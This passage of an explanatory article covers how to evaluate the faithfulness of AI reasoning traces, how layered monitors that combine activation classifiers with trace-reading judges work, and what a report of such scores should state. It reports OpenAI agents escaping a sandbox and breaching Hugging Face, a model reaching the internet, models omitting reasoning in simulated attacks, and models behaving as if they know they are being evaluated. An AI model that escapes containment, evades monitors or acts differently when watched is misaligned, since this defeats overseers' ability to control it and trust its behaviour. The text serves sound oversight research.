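The best figure in the table, CC-SHAP's 0.94, comes from the analogy task, where the edits seem to have failed. To check the edits, the researchers measured how often the supposedly faithful explanation was easier for the edited model to predict than the other one. It nearly always was for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies. Without the analogies, CC-SHAP's average falls to 0.54, slightly below the paraphrase test's 0.56. The check is also imperfect, because a sentence that repeats a fact from the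 prompt is easy for a model to predict whether or not the model uses that fact to answer.

The other two measures, simulatability and the word-insertion test, never scored above 0.08. They give each explanation a pass or fail, so the two explanations usually tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The low scores therefore don't mean that these measures rated unfaithful explanations higher. Zaman and Srivastava also found that tests which record a change in probability did far better than pass-or-fail versions of the same tests. On fact-checking with Qwen, the filler test scored 0.82 when it recorded the change in probability and 0.01 when it was pass-or-fail. Ties probably explain much of that gap too. An evaluator who wants to compare two traces should still use the version that records the change, because she can't rank them with a test that nearly always ties.

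These results are limited evidence about current systems. The explanations were short and synthetic, and scores were generally lower when Qwen wrote its own. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, showed no clear trend on the four measures tried, and no experiment used a reasoning model's long traces. But the results come closer to a real check of the tests that edit text than comparing one test with another does. Wang and colleagues, for example, found weak correlations between Δp and the text tests, which show that the measures disagree but not which of them is wrong.

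### Monitors that use both text and activations

Adding a source of evidence can also make a judge worse. In an AI Security Institute test that Exame reported, the share of violations the judge missed rose from 19% to 51% when it had the full trace.

That comparison leaves out the judge's false alarms. A judge that has become more cautious about flagging records misses more violations but may also flag fewer innocent records, which would make each alarm more likely to be correct. If the written excuses simply persuaded the judge, reading the trace only made its judgments worse. An evaluator can limit the damage by having one judge score the actions before anyone reads the trace, and keeping that score regardless of what the trace contains.

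OpenAI has described a monitoring system that starts with classifiers that read the model's activations. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, these classifiers inspect every token as the model generates it and pass anomalies on to automated review. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool use, according to Business Today, and investigative agents can then go through the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

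The arrangement of the stages affects how many problems such a system catches. Suppose the classifiers flag 90% of real problems and the reviewers recognise 80% of the problems they see. If the reviewers see only what the classifiers flag, the system catches 72%. If they read everything and either stage can flag a problem, it catches 98%, provided the errors are independent. The second arrangement costs much more and raises more false alarms, so the first may still be sensible for a company monitoring a huge volume of text.

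OpenAI tested its system on records of an earlier incident, in which its agents had escaped a *sandbox* (a closed environment for running untrusted code) and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident and knew what to look for, so a live case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how many incidents the system misses, or whether the activations or the text contributed more to detection.

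Activations may become more important as traces become less informative. Financial Express reports that in some successful simulated attacks, GPT-6 Astra wrote no reasoning and only called tools. Without a trace to read, a judge can still examine the model's actions and activations. OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring as one alternative to relying on visible reasoning.

Financial Express also says that Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the monitor relied on traces, some of that drop could be because Astra is harder to monitor. Readers can consider this possibility only because OpenAI published the decline in monitorability along with the better results.

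### What a report of the scores should state

A score such as "25% faithful" is almost impossible to interpret on its own. The table shows the details a reader would also need, using an invented study that combines a cue test with a probe.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | A professor's hint towards a random wrong option, on 500 questions; 120 answers moved to that option |
| Model | Model X, June version, reasoning switched on; raw traces, not summaries |
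| Judge | Model Y with a published rubric; on 200 traces labelled by people, it found 90% of real acknowledgements and wrongly reported one in 10% of the other traces |
| Task difficulty | Graduate-level science; 55% right without the hint |
| Layer | Probe on layer 20 of 40, chosen on separate questions |
| Controls | 8 answers moved to the same option on a second run without the hint; the probe scored at chance with shuffled labels |
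| Result | 30 of 120 traces acknowledged the hint, or 25% (95% interval 18% to 33%) |

The judge's error rates are important because a reader can use them to correct the result:

corrected rate = (reported rate − false reports) / (share of real ones found − false reports)

This gives (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 19%. The correction moves the estimate almost to the bottom of the interval, which accounts only for random variation in which questions the study included. The correction relies on the judge making errors at the same rate on the new traces as on the labelled ones, so both sets should come from the same model and the same kind of question.

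A report should also say who chose the judge. Exame writes that OpenAI temporarily asked the AI Security Institute to use only OpenAI's models to process full traces, and that the institute considered its evaluations less effective and less comparable as a result. A reader who didn't know about the restriction might assume the institute had chosen the judge itself.

Any internal score should be reported with the layer it came from and the score of its control. The layer should be chosen using a separate set of questions, to avoid picking one that scored well by chance. The control is needed because the useful figure is the difference between the two scores.

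The number of cases affects the uncertainty more than readers may expect. If 5 of 20 traces had acknowledged the hint, the rate would still be 25%, but the 95% interval would run from about 11% to 47%. A result of zero needs an interval too, because a system with no failures in 300 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes more broadly that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

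The interval around a test score does not account for the difference between the test and ordinary use. Exame describes a November study in which OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. The rate ranged across models from 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but from 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI examined from real use of Codex, its coding tool. A model that reacts to signs of a test may behave differently, or write different reasoning, when it sees none. A report should therefore state how often the model wrote that it suspected an evaluation during the test, and during ordinary use if the developer has measured that.
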